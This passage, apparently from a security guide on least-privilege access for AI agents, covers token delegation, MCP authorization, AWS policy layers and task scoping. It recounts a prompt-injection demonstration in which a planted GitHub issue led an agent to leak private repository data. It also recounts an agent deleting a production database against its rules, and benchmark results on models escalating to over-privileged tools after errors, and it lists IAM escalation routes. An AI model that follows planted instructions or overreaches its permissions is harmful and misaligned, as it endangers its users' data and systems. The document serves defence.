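A delegated token should allow only what Maya may do, what the agent may do for anyone, and what the current task calls for:

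delegated permissions = user's rights ∩ agent's ceiling ∩ grant for the task

Suppose that Maya was generous in her request and approved some actions the agent turns out not to need:

- Maya's rights = {read logs, restart replica, delete replica, change settings}
- Agent's ceiling = {read logs, restart replica, change settings, roll back release}
- Grant for the task = {read logs, restart replica, delete replica, roll back release}
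- Result = {read logs, restart replica}

The ceiling prevents the agent from deleting anything, even though Maya has the right to delete and approved it. The agent can't roll back a release for her because she isn't allowed to do so herself, and it can't change settings because this task doesn't include that.

The token format doesn't enforce this rule. The scope field is a line of text, and an authorization server could copy every permission the agent requested into it. The token would have a valid signature, so a database that trusted the server would delete the replica. RFC 8693 leaves the trust model and token security to the deployer, but suggests limiting a token's scope and lifetime to reduce abuse.

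The company therefore has to program the authorization server to calculate the intersection. The gateway should also check Maya's current rights when a request arrives, since she may lose a right after the server issues the token. In a rule of this kind from the Coalition for Secure AI, a payment service accepts a request only if the actor is the invoice agent and the user is an accounts-payable analyst. The amount must also be at most 5,000, the supplier must be on an approved list, and a risk score must be below 70.

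Calculating the intersection gets harder when an agent serves a group. The OpenID Foundation asks whose permissions should apply when an agent works for a chat channel of twelve people with different access. If the agent uses the union of their rights, it may post material that some members shouldn't see. Using the intersection, the rights they all share, prevents this but could leave the agent able to do almost nothing. The intersection is the safer default for answers that everyone in the channel can read, and a member who needs more can ask in private. In OAuth's usual model, one person grants access to one program, so the company would have to build support for groups itself.

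### When one agent hands work to another

The incident-response agent may start a log-search agent to read through several million entries. It should pass on permission to read those logs and keep the permission to restart the replica. Narrowing permissions at each handoff is called attenuation. If P₀ is what Maya delegates, P₁ what the incident-response agent passes on, and P₂ what the log-search agent passes on in turn, then:

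P₂ ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀

The Coalition for Secure AI makes the upper limit mandatory: no handoff may give more than the delegating party's effective permissions.

This rule covers each handoff but not an agent that receives work from two other agents. Surapani and colleagues point out that delegation can branch and merge as well as run in a line. A helper that holds an email token from one agent and a payments token from another can use them together, even though each token was properly narrow. The company can avoid this by starting a separate copy of the helper for each task and giving it only that task's token.

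Long chains also give attackers more places to plant instructions and make mistakes harder to trace. The coalition recommends a maximum chain length that fits the organisation's tolerance for risk. Short token lifetimes, restrictions on which services accept a token, and limits on further exchanges can all help enforce it. When a chain includes another company's agents, the example company can't control the chain's full length, but it can still limit the permissions and lifetimes of the tokens it hands over.

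RFC 8693 lets a token record a chain of agents by nesting actor fields, with the current agent outermost and the earliest innermost. The standard treats the earlier agents as information only, so services must not use them in access decisions. If the company wants a depth limit, its authorization server should therefore keep a separate count. The history's accuracy also depends on the issuer's honesty and care. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a write-up posted to an IETF mailing list, notes that nothing protects the individual steps, so an attacker with two or more genuine tokens could combine parts of their histories into a chain that never happened. A signature over the whole token normally prevents later editing, so the danger seems greatest where a server accepts a history without checking it against its own records.

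If Maya cancels the task at 14:07, the cancellation should reach the log-search agent too. The coalition calls for cascading revocation, in which withdrawing one delegation invalidates everything below it. Token exchange under RFC 8693 doesn't provide this, because an exchange is a single event that creates no close link between the old token and the new one. The log-search agent's token would work until it expired unless the company recorded which token came from which and sent the cancellation to every service that might accept the token. The coalition recommends token lifetimes of seconds or minutes for delegation, which limits the harm if that message fails to arrive.

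### Adding restrictions with macaroons

With token exchange, an agent has to contact the authorization server each time it needs a narrower token. A macaroon is a token that its holder can narrow without contacting the server. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, call such tokens "a natural fit for delegation chains", because any holder can add restrictions and nobody can remove them.

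Macaroons use a function called HMAC, which combines a secret key and some text into a short code. Someone without the key can't produce the right code or work backwards from the code to the key. A log service with the secret key K could issue a macaroon for its logs, and two restrictions might follow:

- c₀ = HMAC(K, "access to logs")
- c₁ = HMAC(c₀, "orders database only")
- c₂ = HMAC(c₁, "until 14:10")

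The incident-response agent receives the first two lines of text and the code c₁. To add the time limit, it uses c₁ as the key to calculate the next code, c₂. It then gives the log-search agent all three lines of text and c₂, but not c₁. The log-search agent can't delete the time limit undetected, because the shorter text requires c₁, which it can't calculate from c₂. The log service knows K, so it can recalculate the codes and compare the last one with the code it received. It must then check that the request meets every restriction.

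The incident-response agent still has its broader macaroon, and the protection fails if the agent passes on that one by mistake. Anyone who presents a macaroon can use it unless one of its restrictions ties it to a particular holder. Because the agents can add restrictions without contacting a server, the company has no central record of the handoff unless the agents or the log service create one.

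### Standards in progress

*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a token for work that passes through many services inside one organisation. The token keeps the user's identity, the software's identity and the authorization context together along the whole route. The draft reached revision 11 on 30 July 2026. In August, it had consensus in the IETF working group and was waiting for a write-up. The target for submitting it to the group that approves standards was December. The proposal to extend these tokens to AI agents is at a much earlier stage.

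Another proposal, the identity assertion grant, covers tools run by other companies. Maya's employer's identity provider issues a signed statement about her. The tool's authorization server accepts the statement because it already trusts that provider for single sign-on, and returns an access token. Otherwise, Maya might have to approve access separately for each outside tool her agent uses. The IETF's *I-D Action* (2026) announced revision 03 of the draft on 22 April.

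The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has adopted this grant as an optional extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization. It lets an administrator decide which tools Maya's software can reach, based on her role and groups. This gives the company central control, but a role is much broader than a task, so the company still needs to calculate the intersection for each piece of work. WorkOS's *Inside the ID-JAG* (2026) reports that the extension became stable in June. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that the grant is still a draft, so details could change, and support varies between products.

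MCP's own access rules changed with its revision of 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. The rules apply to servers that agents reach over the web, while a tool running on the same machine takes its credentials from its surroundings. For web connections that use the rules, the main requirements are:

- The agent's software must name the intended server whenever it requests a token.
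- The server must reject any token that wasn't issued for it.
- The server must not pass the agent's token on to another service.

Because of the ban on passing tokens along, an MCP server that connects a client to a database has to get a separate token for the database. If the server forwarded the token it received, the database couldn't distinguish the server's requests from the original client's.

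When a request needs more permission than the token allows, an MCP server should refuse it and list the missing permissions. Software acting for a user should then ask for a broader token, while software acting for itself may ask or stop. The new request should include the permissions the software asked for earlier, so that it doesn't lose any. This avoids repeated approvals, but the token can accumulate permissions over a long session as the agent changes tasks. The company could prevent this by starting a new session for each task.

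Many live servers don't follow these rules. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues, which found that more than 40% of 7,973 live MCP servers offered tools with no authentication. Zhou's team also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each. The study came before the July revision, but existing servers keep these flaws until their operators fix them.

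### A test with hijacked agents

Dantuluri and Sundi's August 2026 study asks what an agent can do once an attacker controls everything its model produces. An adequate system, by their standard, still keeps the agent within the authority someone delegated to it. They consider four threats:

- a confused deputy, which uses legitimate authority for an attacker's purpose
- token theft, in which the attacker reuses a stolen credential elsewhere
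- privilege escalation, in which injected text makes an agent acquire or use permissions beyond its task
- a compromised sub-agent whose permissions are too broad

From these they derive eight requirements. The table shows which threats each one addresses and how they rate MCP's July rules against it.

| Requirement | Threats | MCP by default |
|---|---|---|
| Trace each handoff to a person's grant | Confused deputy, sub-agent | Partial |
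| Let permissions only narrow | Confused deputy, escalation, sub-agent | Absent |
| Tie each token to one workload | Theft | Partial |
| Issue short-lived credentials | Theft, escalation | Provided |
| Replace keys and secrets automatically | Theft | Partial |
| Make revocation reach every enforcement point | Confused deputy, sub-agent | Partial |
| Keep a complete, tamper-evident log | All, for detection | Absent |
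| Decide access outside the model | All | Partial |

Everything else depends on deciding access outside the model, since a hijacked model that controls its own access can simply grant it.

Dantuluri and Sundi assessed four widely used products. For LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, they ran a real workflow with a scripted agent in place of a model and observed whether forbidden tool calls went through. For CrewAI and AutoGen, two similar toolkits, they read the code that runs tools. They assessed MCP from its specification. By default, the three toolkits met none of the eight requirements and prevented none of the four threats. MCP gave partial protection against token theft and none against the other three threats.

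The finding about the toolkits is plausible, and a separate audit by Mellafe Zuvic reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph. But none of the three toolkits is presented as an access system, and a developer can add one. The MCP ratings are less certain because two of the paper's tables are inconsistent. One gives MCP partial credit for replacing keys and for revocation, while the other puts both outside what its rules cover.

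Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, an enforcement point between agents and their tools, in about 160 lines of Python. It issues a narrower, short-lived token at each handoff, ties the token to the receiving agent's workload identity, and checks every tool call. They compared it with a baseline that gave every agent the same broad bearer token and left the choice of actions to the model. The broker stopped all four attacks that had succeeded against the baseline. It also withstood 11 attacks on its own design, such as removing a restriction or using an expired token, and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens.

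The forgery result is what a correct HMAC implementation should produce. It rules out some serious programming errors but doesn't cover theft of the broker's secret key. In another test, a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's workload identity, so the protection depends on the security of the system that issues those identities.

A simulation of 2,000 random delegations measured how much damage a compromised sub-agent could do in a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions. The sub-agent could reach all 8,100 every time with the shared token, but a mean of only 1.5 with the broker. Both numbers follow largely from the setup, since 8,100 is the size of the environment and 1.5 is the average size of the tasks. The useful finding is that the broker kept each sub-agent to its task however large the environment was. A company whose tasks need 300 permissions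 would get a figure much higher than 1.5.

Each access decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, far less time than a model takes to answer. Running the broker as a separate service would add network delay and maintenance work. Dantuluri and Sundi didn't connect the broker to any of the four products or test it with a live model, and they haven't released the code. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles, so they have a commercial interest in showing that the gap exists and that a broker closes it.

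They also report that the broker blocks the confused deputy, which they define as an agent that has permission but uses it in a way nobody intended. This holds only for misuse that goes beyond the grant, because the broker compares actions with the grant and cannot judge their purpose. If Maya's task lets the agent restart the replica, injected text could make it restart the replica every minute until 14:10. Each request would have a valid token, and the log would correctly name both Maya and the agent.

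## Permission sets and the limits placed above them

A delegated token can pass on only permissions already granted. At the example company, AWS policies grant these permissions, and several kinds of policy can apply to one request. So an engineer who reads only the deployment agent's own policy may overestimate or underestimate what the agent can do.

### How AWS calculates effective permissions

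AWS has nine types of policy. For an agent that works through a role, these matter most:

- Identity policies, which an administrator attaches to the role, grant it actions on resources.
- A permissions boundary on the role caps what its identity policies can grant. It grants nothing itself.
- A service control policy caps every user and role in an account or group of accounts. A resource control policy does the same for the resources there.
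- A session policy narrows one session. Whoever starts the session supplies it.
- A resource policy belongs to a resource, such as a bucket, and names the principals that may use it.

If the resource has no policy of its own, the result is:

effective permissions = (I ∩ B ∩ S ∩ O) − D

Here I is everything the identity policies allow, B is what the boundary allows, S is what the session policy allows, O is what the organisation-wide limits allow, and D is everything that any policy explicitly denies. A missing boundary or session policy imposes no limit. AWS checks for explicit denials first (AWS, 2025).

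Suppose a rushed engineer gave the deployment agent an identity policy covering every function and database in production. The agent is now releasing a change to the orders service, and its launcher has supplied a session policy for that service alone:

| Request | Identity policy | Boundary | Session policy | Organisation limits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release orders code | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allow | Allowed |
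| Release billing code | Allows | Allows | No grant | Allow | Refused |
| Delete orders database | Allows | No grant | No grant | Allow | Refused |
| Switch off activity logs | No grant | No grant | No grant | Deny | Refused |

A session policy can limit a session to a small part of what its role allows. In an example on the AWS security blog, an administrator named John assumes a role with full administrative rights and passes a session policy that limits that session to reading one bucket. However, John could start another session without the policy. The agent's launcher should therefore start the session, and the agent itself should not have permission to assume the role.

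Resource policies complicate the calculation. Within one account, a bucket's policy can grant access without any help from an identity policy, so AWS takes the union of the two. Whether the ceilings then apply depends on whom the bucket's policy names. If R stands for grants to the agent's role and Rₛ for grants to one particular session of that role, then:

effective permissions = ((((I ∪ R) ∩ B ∩ S) ∪ Rₛ) ∩ O) − D

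The boundary and the session policy don't limit a grant made to the session. They also don't limit a grant from a bucket policy that names everyone and uses a condition to narrow access to one role, which an administrator could easily mistake for naming the role directly. Explicit denials and organisation-wide limits still apply in both cases.

For this reason, an administrator should explicitly deny anything that must never happen, rather than just leave it out of the boundary. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* describes a user, Nikhil, whose boundary denies him the logs bucket and doesn't mention Secrets Manager, the service that stores passwords. If someone edits the bucket's policy to let Nikhil in, AWS still refuses him, but the same edit to a secret's policy lets him read the secret.

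### Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud attaches grants to an organisation, a folder, a project or a single resource, and each grant covers everything below that point. An allow policy lower down cannot remove access granted higher up. Google Cloud checks deny policies before allow policies, and its principal access boundaries limit which resources a principal can reach.

In Microsoft Azure, an administrator assigns roles to a principal at a chosen level, and the principal's permissions are the sum of those assignments. Microsoft describes the same arrangement for agents built in its Foundry service, where administrators assign roles to each agent's own identity. Azure has no close equivalent of the AWS boundary on a single role, and customers have little direct control over its deny assignments. The level of a grant therefore matters more in Azure than in AWS, because fewer higher-level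 limits can restrict a grant that is too broad.

### Roles and attributes

Under role-based access, the company writes a permission set for each job and assigns it to people or agents. A reviewer can see who has each role and what it allows. Roles multiply when people or agents in the same job need different access. Keeping five jobs, four products and two accounts separate would take 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 roles. Few teams want to maintain that many, so they merge some and widen others. NIST notes that access control has become more fine-grained over time, but that broad role-based entitlements persist because of old technology, poor set-up and the gradual build-up of permissions.

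Attribute-based access compares labels when a request arrives. For example, one policy could let a deployment agent update a function whenever the "product" label on the agent's session matches the one on the function. Adding a product then requires new labels but no new roles.

The labels have to be right, however. If an engineer copies a billing function to start a new orders function and forgets to change its label, the agent that releases billing code can also access the new function. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) points out that AWS classifies every action as List, Read, Tagging, Write or Permissions management. Once labels decide access, anyone who can edit them can also change permissions, so few agents should have tagging rights. Labels also make it harder to work out who can delete a particular database, because the answer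 depends on the labels on every session.

The example company has only fourteen people and agents, so roles are enough. If it adds products, it could keep one role per job and use a label to specify the product.

### A permission set for the deployment agent

The company runs its code on Lambda, an AWS service for running functions without managing servers. This identity policy lets the deployment agent release the orders service. The account number is invented.

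```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "ReleaseOrdersCode",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": [
        "lambda:GetFunctionConfiguration",
        "lambda:UpdateFunctionCode",
        "lambda:PublishVersion",
        "lambda:UpdateAlias"
      ],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:lambda:eu-west-1:222222222222:function:orders-*"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "ReadFinishedBuilds",
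      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-releases/orders/*"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "NoAccessChanges",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": ["iam:*", "organizations:*"],
      "Resource": "*"
    }
  ]
}
```

The first statement lets the agent read a function's settings, upload new code, save it as a numbered version and point live traffic at that version. The agent can undo a bad release by pointing traffic back at the old version, so it needs no separate permission for rollbacks. It can't delete functions or change their settings. The settings it can read include environment variables, so the engineers mustn't keep passwords there. The pattern "orders-*" covers every function whose name starts with "orders-", including any "orders-admin" that somebody creates next year.

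The second statement lets the agent fetch finished builds but not alter them. The third matters if someone later attaches a broader policy to the same role. Until then it has no effect, because AWS already denies any request that no policy allows.

The agent can still do more than these lines list, because code on Lambda runs under the function's own role. If the orders functions can read customer records, any code the agent releases to them can too. Limiting the agent to one bucket of builds doesn't prevent this, because it can also upload code directly. The company can block such uploads by setting Lambda to reject any package that the company's build system hasn't signed.

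### How a principal can raise its own access

Some permissions are dangerous mainly because their holder can turn them into others:

| Permission | How the holder gains access | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a role's policies (iam:PutRolePolicy) | Grants its own role more | A boundary, which caps the new grant too |
| Remove a boundary (iam:DeleteRolePermissionsBoundary) | Lifts the ceiling | An explicit denial |
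| Rewrite a shared policy (iam:CreatePolicyVersion) | Widens the policy that serves as its ceiling | An explicit denial for that policy |
| Create keys for others (iam:CreateAccessKey) | Acts as a more powerful user | A boundary that leaves it out |
| Pass a role to a service (iam:PassRole) | Runs a program under a stronger role | A short list of roles it may pass |

The least obvious way around an agent's permissions boundary is to pass a role to an AWS service. Many AWS services run under a role that the customer chooses. An agent that can create functions and pass any role could create a function, assign it the administrator's role, and have its code grant the agent any permissions it chooses. The agent's own boundary doesn't apply to the function's requests, because they come from another role. The company has to limit which roles the agent may pass and put a boundary on each of those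 roles as well.

AWS's documentation on boundaries gives an example. María, an administrator, wants Zhang to create user accounts without gaining her permissions. She gives him a boundary that lets him create a user only if he gives the new account a second boundary that she wrote. His boundary also stops him from editing or removing either one. Zhang's ordinary permissions policy allows every action in the access system, but his boundary limits which of them he can take. When he tries to create Nikhil's account and forgets to attach the second boundary, AWS refuses the request. He attaches it and tries again, and the request succeeds.

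The example also has weaknesses. AWS notes that Zhang can create a user with storage access that he lacks himself, so María is in effect trusting him with storage. He can also create keys for any user except María, so if the company had a second administrator, he could create a key for that account and use it. A team that copies the example should exclude every powerful account from the permission to create keys.

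The same approach works for a deployment agent that has to build infrastructure as well as release code. AWS's *Creating a permissions boundary* describes a setup in which developers use CloudFormation, a service that builds resources from a template, and CloudFormation acts under its own role. Developers can create roles this way only if the names start with "app/", and a boundary limits the permissions those roles can have.

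AWS applies its ceilings to each request separately, so they miss permissions that are dangerous only in combination. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose a ceiling under which no session may ever have all three of untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to communicate externally or make changes. Permissions the session has already given back still count, because what the agent read stays in the model's context. The drawback is that a copy of the incident-response agent that had read both customer records and logs containing strangers' text could no longer carry out a repair, so another session would have to do it. Nobody has tested the design in use.

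### Different permission sets for people and agents

Microsoft (2026) recommends giving each agent roles based on its tasks and limited to the resources it needs. An incident-response agent would therefore get its own roles rather than share the on-call engineer's, although the two do much the same work and sharing a role would be simple. One reason to separate them is how agents behave when something fails.

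Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, gave eight models 544 simulated tasks from ToolPrivBench, an existing benchmark. Each task came with three ordinary tools and three with much wider powers, and any of the six could complete it. To change an employee's manager, for instance, a model could use the normal personnel system or bypass that system's checks by writing directly to the staff database. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, but a second call would have worked.

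The researchers counted how often a model used a powerful tool while an ordinary one remained untried, and how often it finished without any powerful tool. They then repeated the tasks with a label on each tool showing its level of privilege and an instruction to prefer the least:

| Model | Escalated early, no help | With label and instruction | Finished safely, no help | With label and instruction |
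|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 6.8% | 11.8% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

Tool failures caused most of this behaviour in the Qwen3 models, the only ones for which the comparison is informative. When every tool worked on the first try, Qwen3-30B-A3B used a powerful one in 6.1% of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a low safe-completion rate mainly because it tended to stop and report errors, which an operator would often want. Labels alone mostly delayed escalation. Several models tried all the ordinary tools once and then used a powerful one.

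The tools and their failures were artificial, each condition ran only once, and the eight models didn't include the newest ones. However, *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes a separate benchmark, FORTIS, which tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and also found substantial over-privilege in the skills they chose.

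If the incident-response agent's permission set leaves out the right to delete a replica, a temporary error causes only a delay and perhaps a call to the engineer. The engineer can keep that right, since she uses it rarely and knows which database she is looking at. An agent's permission set doesn't have to be smaller than a person's in every respect. For example, the cost-reporting agent has to read every team's bills, which some analysts aren't allowed to do.

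### Separate accounts

Even careful policies contain mistakes, and account boundaries limit the access that one mistake can grant. Within an account, a single mistaken policy can grant access to a resource, but a request from another account must be allowed by a policy in each account.

An engineer in the test account who writes `"Resource": "*"`, meaning every resource, exposes only what is in that account. Production would be exposed only if someone in the production account made a second mistake. If test and production shared one account, the same line would cover the customers' databases, and the company would depend on every policy naming its resources correctly.

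Separate test and production accounts are especially useful for agents because agents create and change so much. The coding agent can have broad permissions in the test account, where it needs room to experiment, and none in production. The deployment agent needs access to production, so the company gives it a role in that account with a trust policy that allows only the deployment agent to assume it.

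Separate accounts also make organisation-wide limits easier to write. A service control policy on the production account can stop everyone in it, including the root user, from switching off logging. These limits don't apply to the account that manages the organisation, so the company should keep agents out of that account.

More accounts require more set-up, and engineers have to switch between them. The protection also fails if somebody leaves a production credential where an agent in the test environment can find it.

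### A token for web addresses that could delete a database

PocketOS lost its production database this way in April 2026, through the Railway token that its Cursor agent found while working in staging. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the company created the token to add and remove custom web domains. Nobody there knew that it could also delete volumes, the disks that hold databases. The agent was running on Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, both Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's project rules prohibited destructive steps.

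When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of an earlier choice is weak evidence of why it made that choice. But a token that worked only in staging should have kept such a guess from affecting production.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether such a token was available. Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root" and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists tokens for an account, a workspace or a single project, and OAuth access with finer permissions. He says customers can also limit a project token to one environment. He accepts that PocketOS's token had the broadest scope and that Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice clear.

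The narrower tokens on Abdelwahab's list limit where a token works, while Crane also wanted to limit what it can do. If the domains belonged to production services, a token limited to the production environment could still have deleted the database, so only a limit on actions would have matched the job.

When Crane wrote his post, Railway had not yet recovered the data. PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup, and its customers were rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails. Railway keeps a separate set of disaster backups off-site, and it now also delays the deletion of ordinary backups. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the delay on API deletions. That delay would have prevented most of the damage to PocketOS, but it doesn't narrow what any token can do.

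### Comparing permissions granted with permissions used

PocketOS didn't know what its token allowed, and large organisations have had the same problem for years. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite Microsoft's 2023 analysis of several clouds, in which identities used 1% of their permissions. They also cite a 2022 study in which researchers found that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs that run when code changes) were over-privileged.

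Both figures are dated and need careful interpretation. Microsoft's counts each permission equally, so an unused right to list files weighs as much as an unused right to delete them. The GitHub figure shows how many workflows had excess permissions, but not how much excess each had. It also reflects a default of write access, which GitHub changed to read-only for new repositories in February 2023.

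More recent figures concern agents and tend to measure their choices. The original ToolPrivBench study found that 6 of 11 models picked an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of its scenarios. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa also describe the gap between granted and needed access in one common set-up. An agent connected to GitHub with an older type of token can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two of those tools (about 5%), both read-only, and no access to the other repositories.

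A company can shrink such gaps by right-sizing, which means cutting permissions down to those that a principal uses:

1. Collect records of what each role does. On AWS this includes turning on logs for reads of individual files, which are off by default.
2. Subtract the actions and resources that the role used from those it has.
3. Draft a smaller policy and send it to the owner, with the date on which the agent last used each permission marked for removal.
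4. Run the agent's normal jobs under the new policy in the test account. Then apply it in production, watch for refused requests, and keep the old policy ready to restore.

AWS can draft a policy from up to 90 days of logs. The logs don't record role passing, so the owner has to add that permission by hand if the agent needs it.

The company should test each policy because a tighter one can make an agent worse at its job. *Permission Denied* (2026) evaluated 12 coding agents on command-line tasks under increasingly strict security policies and found that the effects on performance and cost varied from model to model. The company should therefore test the policy again when it changes the model behind an agent.

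### Where past use misleads

Usage logs say little about emergencies. If the incident-response agent needs to restore a database once a year on average, and such incidents arrive at random, the chance that a 90-day log contains no restoration is:

e^(−90/365) ≈ 0.78

Of ten such permissions, a simple comparison would mark about eight for removal. If the company removed them, the agent would fail in the incident it was built to handle. The owner should list emergency permissions separately and rehearse using them so that they appear in the logs. The company can also remove them from the agent's everyday set and grant them only during an incident.

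Agents cause two further problems. A new model, prompt or tool can change how an agent reaches the same result, so last quarter's log comes from a slightly different agent. An agent may also use permissions it doesn't need. If it responds to a temporary error by writing straight to the staff database, the log records that permission as used, and right-sizing keeps it. Right-sizing also keeps any permissions a hijacked agent used before somebody noticed.

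For ordinary software, a company can examine the code instead. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026), a study of applications built from small cloud functions, presents PrivLess, a tool that finds each function's requests to cloud services, looks up the permissions they require, and compares them with what the developer granted. This catches requests in rarely used branches that a log might miss. But the tool can overlook permissions that the code never mentions, such as permission to write to a log while running. PrivLess therefore restores some of the developer's original grants, but it doesn't add write access to a function that only reads. The method suits the tools an agent calls better than the agent itself, which has no fixed program.

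### Policies written by models

A language model can draft a policy from a plain description of a job. In *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025) had models write AWS-style policies from either a list of requests to allow or deny or a description in ordinary language. Their early results supported using precise, structured prompts when the model is given no worked examples. Models have improved greatly since early 2025, but the advice is still sensible because a vague request leaves the model to guess what the job includes.

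*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng et al., 2026) tested that guess with AuthBench, a benchmark of 120 realistic command-line tasks. For each task, a model sees the instruction and the environment and writes a policy stating which files the agent may read, change or run. People reviewed the correct answers, and programs check whether the task still works under the policy and whether an attack succeeds.

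*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* summarises the AuthBench results as showing that leading models both withheld access the task needed and granted access it didn't. Telling a model to be stricter would therefore not be enough, since it could remove the wrong permissions. AuthBench covers files on one machine, and cloud policies have more layers, so its results don't show how often a model would get an AWS policy wrong.

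The example company could still let a model write first drafts. Before a draft takes effect, software can check it against a list of requests that must succeed and a list of requests that AWS must refuse. An engineer should then review the drafts that pass, looking mainly for excess permissions, since those cause no error message. A boundary that the model can't edit limits the permissions that any approved draft can grant.

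## Narrowing an agent's permissions to one task

The deployment agent's policy covers every function whose name starts with "orders-", although a typical release changes only one of them. The policy is that broad because it has to serve every release the agent might make. If an agent's tasks need the permissions T₁, T₂ and so on, its role must contain all of them:

role = T₁ ∪ T₂ ∪ … ∪ Tₙ

Permissions in an agent's role that its current task doesn't need add risk without any benefit. Suppose the company's coding agent can change ten repositories of similar size, and each ticket concerns only one. During any ticket, nine tenths of the code the agent can change is unrelated to its task.

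Employees also hold more permissions than any one task needs, and companies accept this because nobody wants to file a request before every piece of work. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that agents are different because their tasks arrive as text, from which a program can work out the permissions for each task in milliseconds.

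A role can also permit an action that nobody asked for. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but its task was to process invoices, and a renewal commits the company to a contract.

### How a public issue exposed private repositories

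In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated how excess permissions can cause harm. Its researchers set up a GitHub account for an invented user, with one public repository and several private ones. They connected Claude 4 Opus to the account through GitHub's MCP server, using a token that gave access to every repository. Then, acting as the attacker, they opened an issue in the public repository, which any GitHub user can do. The issue asked for more information about the author and their other projects.

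When the user told the agent to look at the open issues, it read the planted one and followed its instructions. It opened the private repositories and put details from them into a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public one, where anyone could read them. These included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move abroad.

The user's task required the agent to read issues, edit files and open a pull request, all in one repository. GitHub's fine-grained access tokens can grant exactly that access, because the user picks both the repositories and the permissions. With a token for the public repository alone, the agent would still have followed the instructions in the issue, but GitHub would have denied it access to the private repositories.

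Hiding tools from the agent would not have worked, because the attack used the same tools as the legitimate task and differed only in the repository named in the calls. Even with the narrower token, planted text could make the agent propose harmful code to the public repository, and a reviewer would have to catch it.

### Five levels of access

Surapani and colleagues list five levels at which a company can narrow an agent's access. The table applies them to Maya's request to find out why the orders database is slow.

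| Level | Limit for this task |
|---|---|
| Visible tools | The agent sees only the tools for logs, measurements and restarts |
| Individual call | The enforcement point checks every call and allows one restart |
| Arguments | The restart tool accepts only the name "orders-replica" |
| Data returned | The log tool removes customers' names and addresses |
| Sub-agent | The log-search agent can read logs but can't restart anything |

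According to the audit in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), common toolkits for building agents tend to let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default they don't check whether a particular call is allowed.

Checks on arguments work only if the enforcement point can interpret the arguments. It can check a replica's name against a list. But if a tool accepts any shell command as its argument, a rule that allows the tool allows nearly everything the machine can do. The company would have to replace the tool with several narrow ones or confine it to a sandbox.

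The main danger with sub-agents is that the first agent may already have read an attacker's text when it decides which permissions to pass on. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents CapScope, a system for coding agents that sets a limit on permissions for the whole task before the agent reads any text from the repository. The agent proposes permissions for each subtask it hands over, and CapScope derives the sub-agent's permissions from that limit.

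### Writing the task into the request

OAuth tokens usually express permissions as short labels such as "replica:restart". Such a label doesn't specify which replica the agent may restart or how often. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests, published as RFC 9396 in 2023, lets a program ask for structured permissions instead. For Maya's task, the request might contain:

```
"authorization_details": [
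  {
    "type": "database_repair",
    "locations": ["https://orders.company.example"],
    "actions": ["restart"],
    "identifier": "orders-replica",
    "max_uses": 1
  }
]
```

The standard defines the first four fields, and the company added the last. The authorization server can show these details to Maya before she approves them and can include them in the token. The gateway in front of the database has to interpret every field and count the restarts. RFC 9396 supplies only the format, so the company still has to decide what each task needs.

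The company could also keep the grants in a central system. OpenFGA's *Task-Based Authorization*, a guide to an open-source authorization system, describes agents that start with no permissions and receive only those a task requires, such as the right to create a ticket in one project. OpenAI recommends issuing a token for the task, bound to the running agent and to whoever started the work. The agent's software then exchanges this token for narrower credentials, each for a particular resource and action.

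### How Progent checks each tool call

Writing limits by hand for each of hundreds of different tasks would take too long. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the limits and ordinary software enforces them. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids a tool and can set conditions on its arguments. A rule that forbids a call overrides one that allows it, and Progent refuses any call that no rule covers.

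In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the actions in an email from Alice with the subject "TODOs for the week":

1. From the user's request alone, the policy model writes a first policy. It allows only a search for emails from Alice with that subject.
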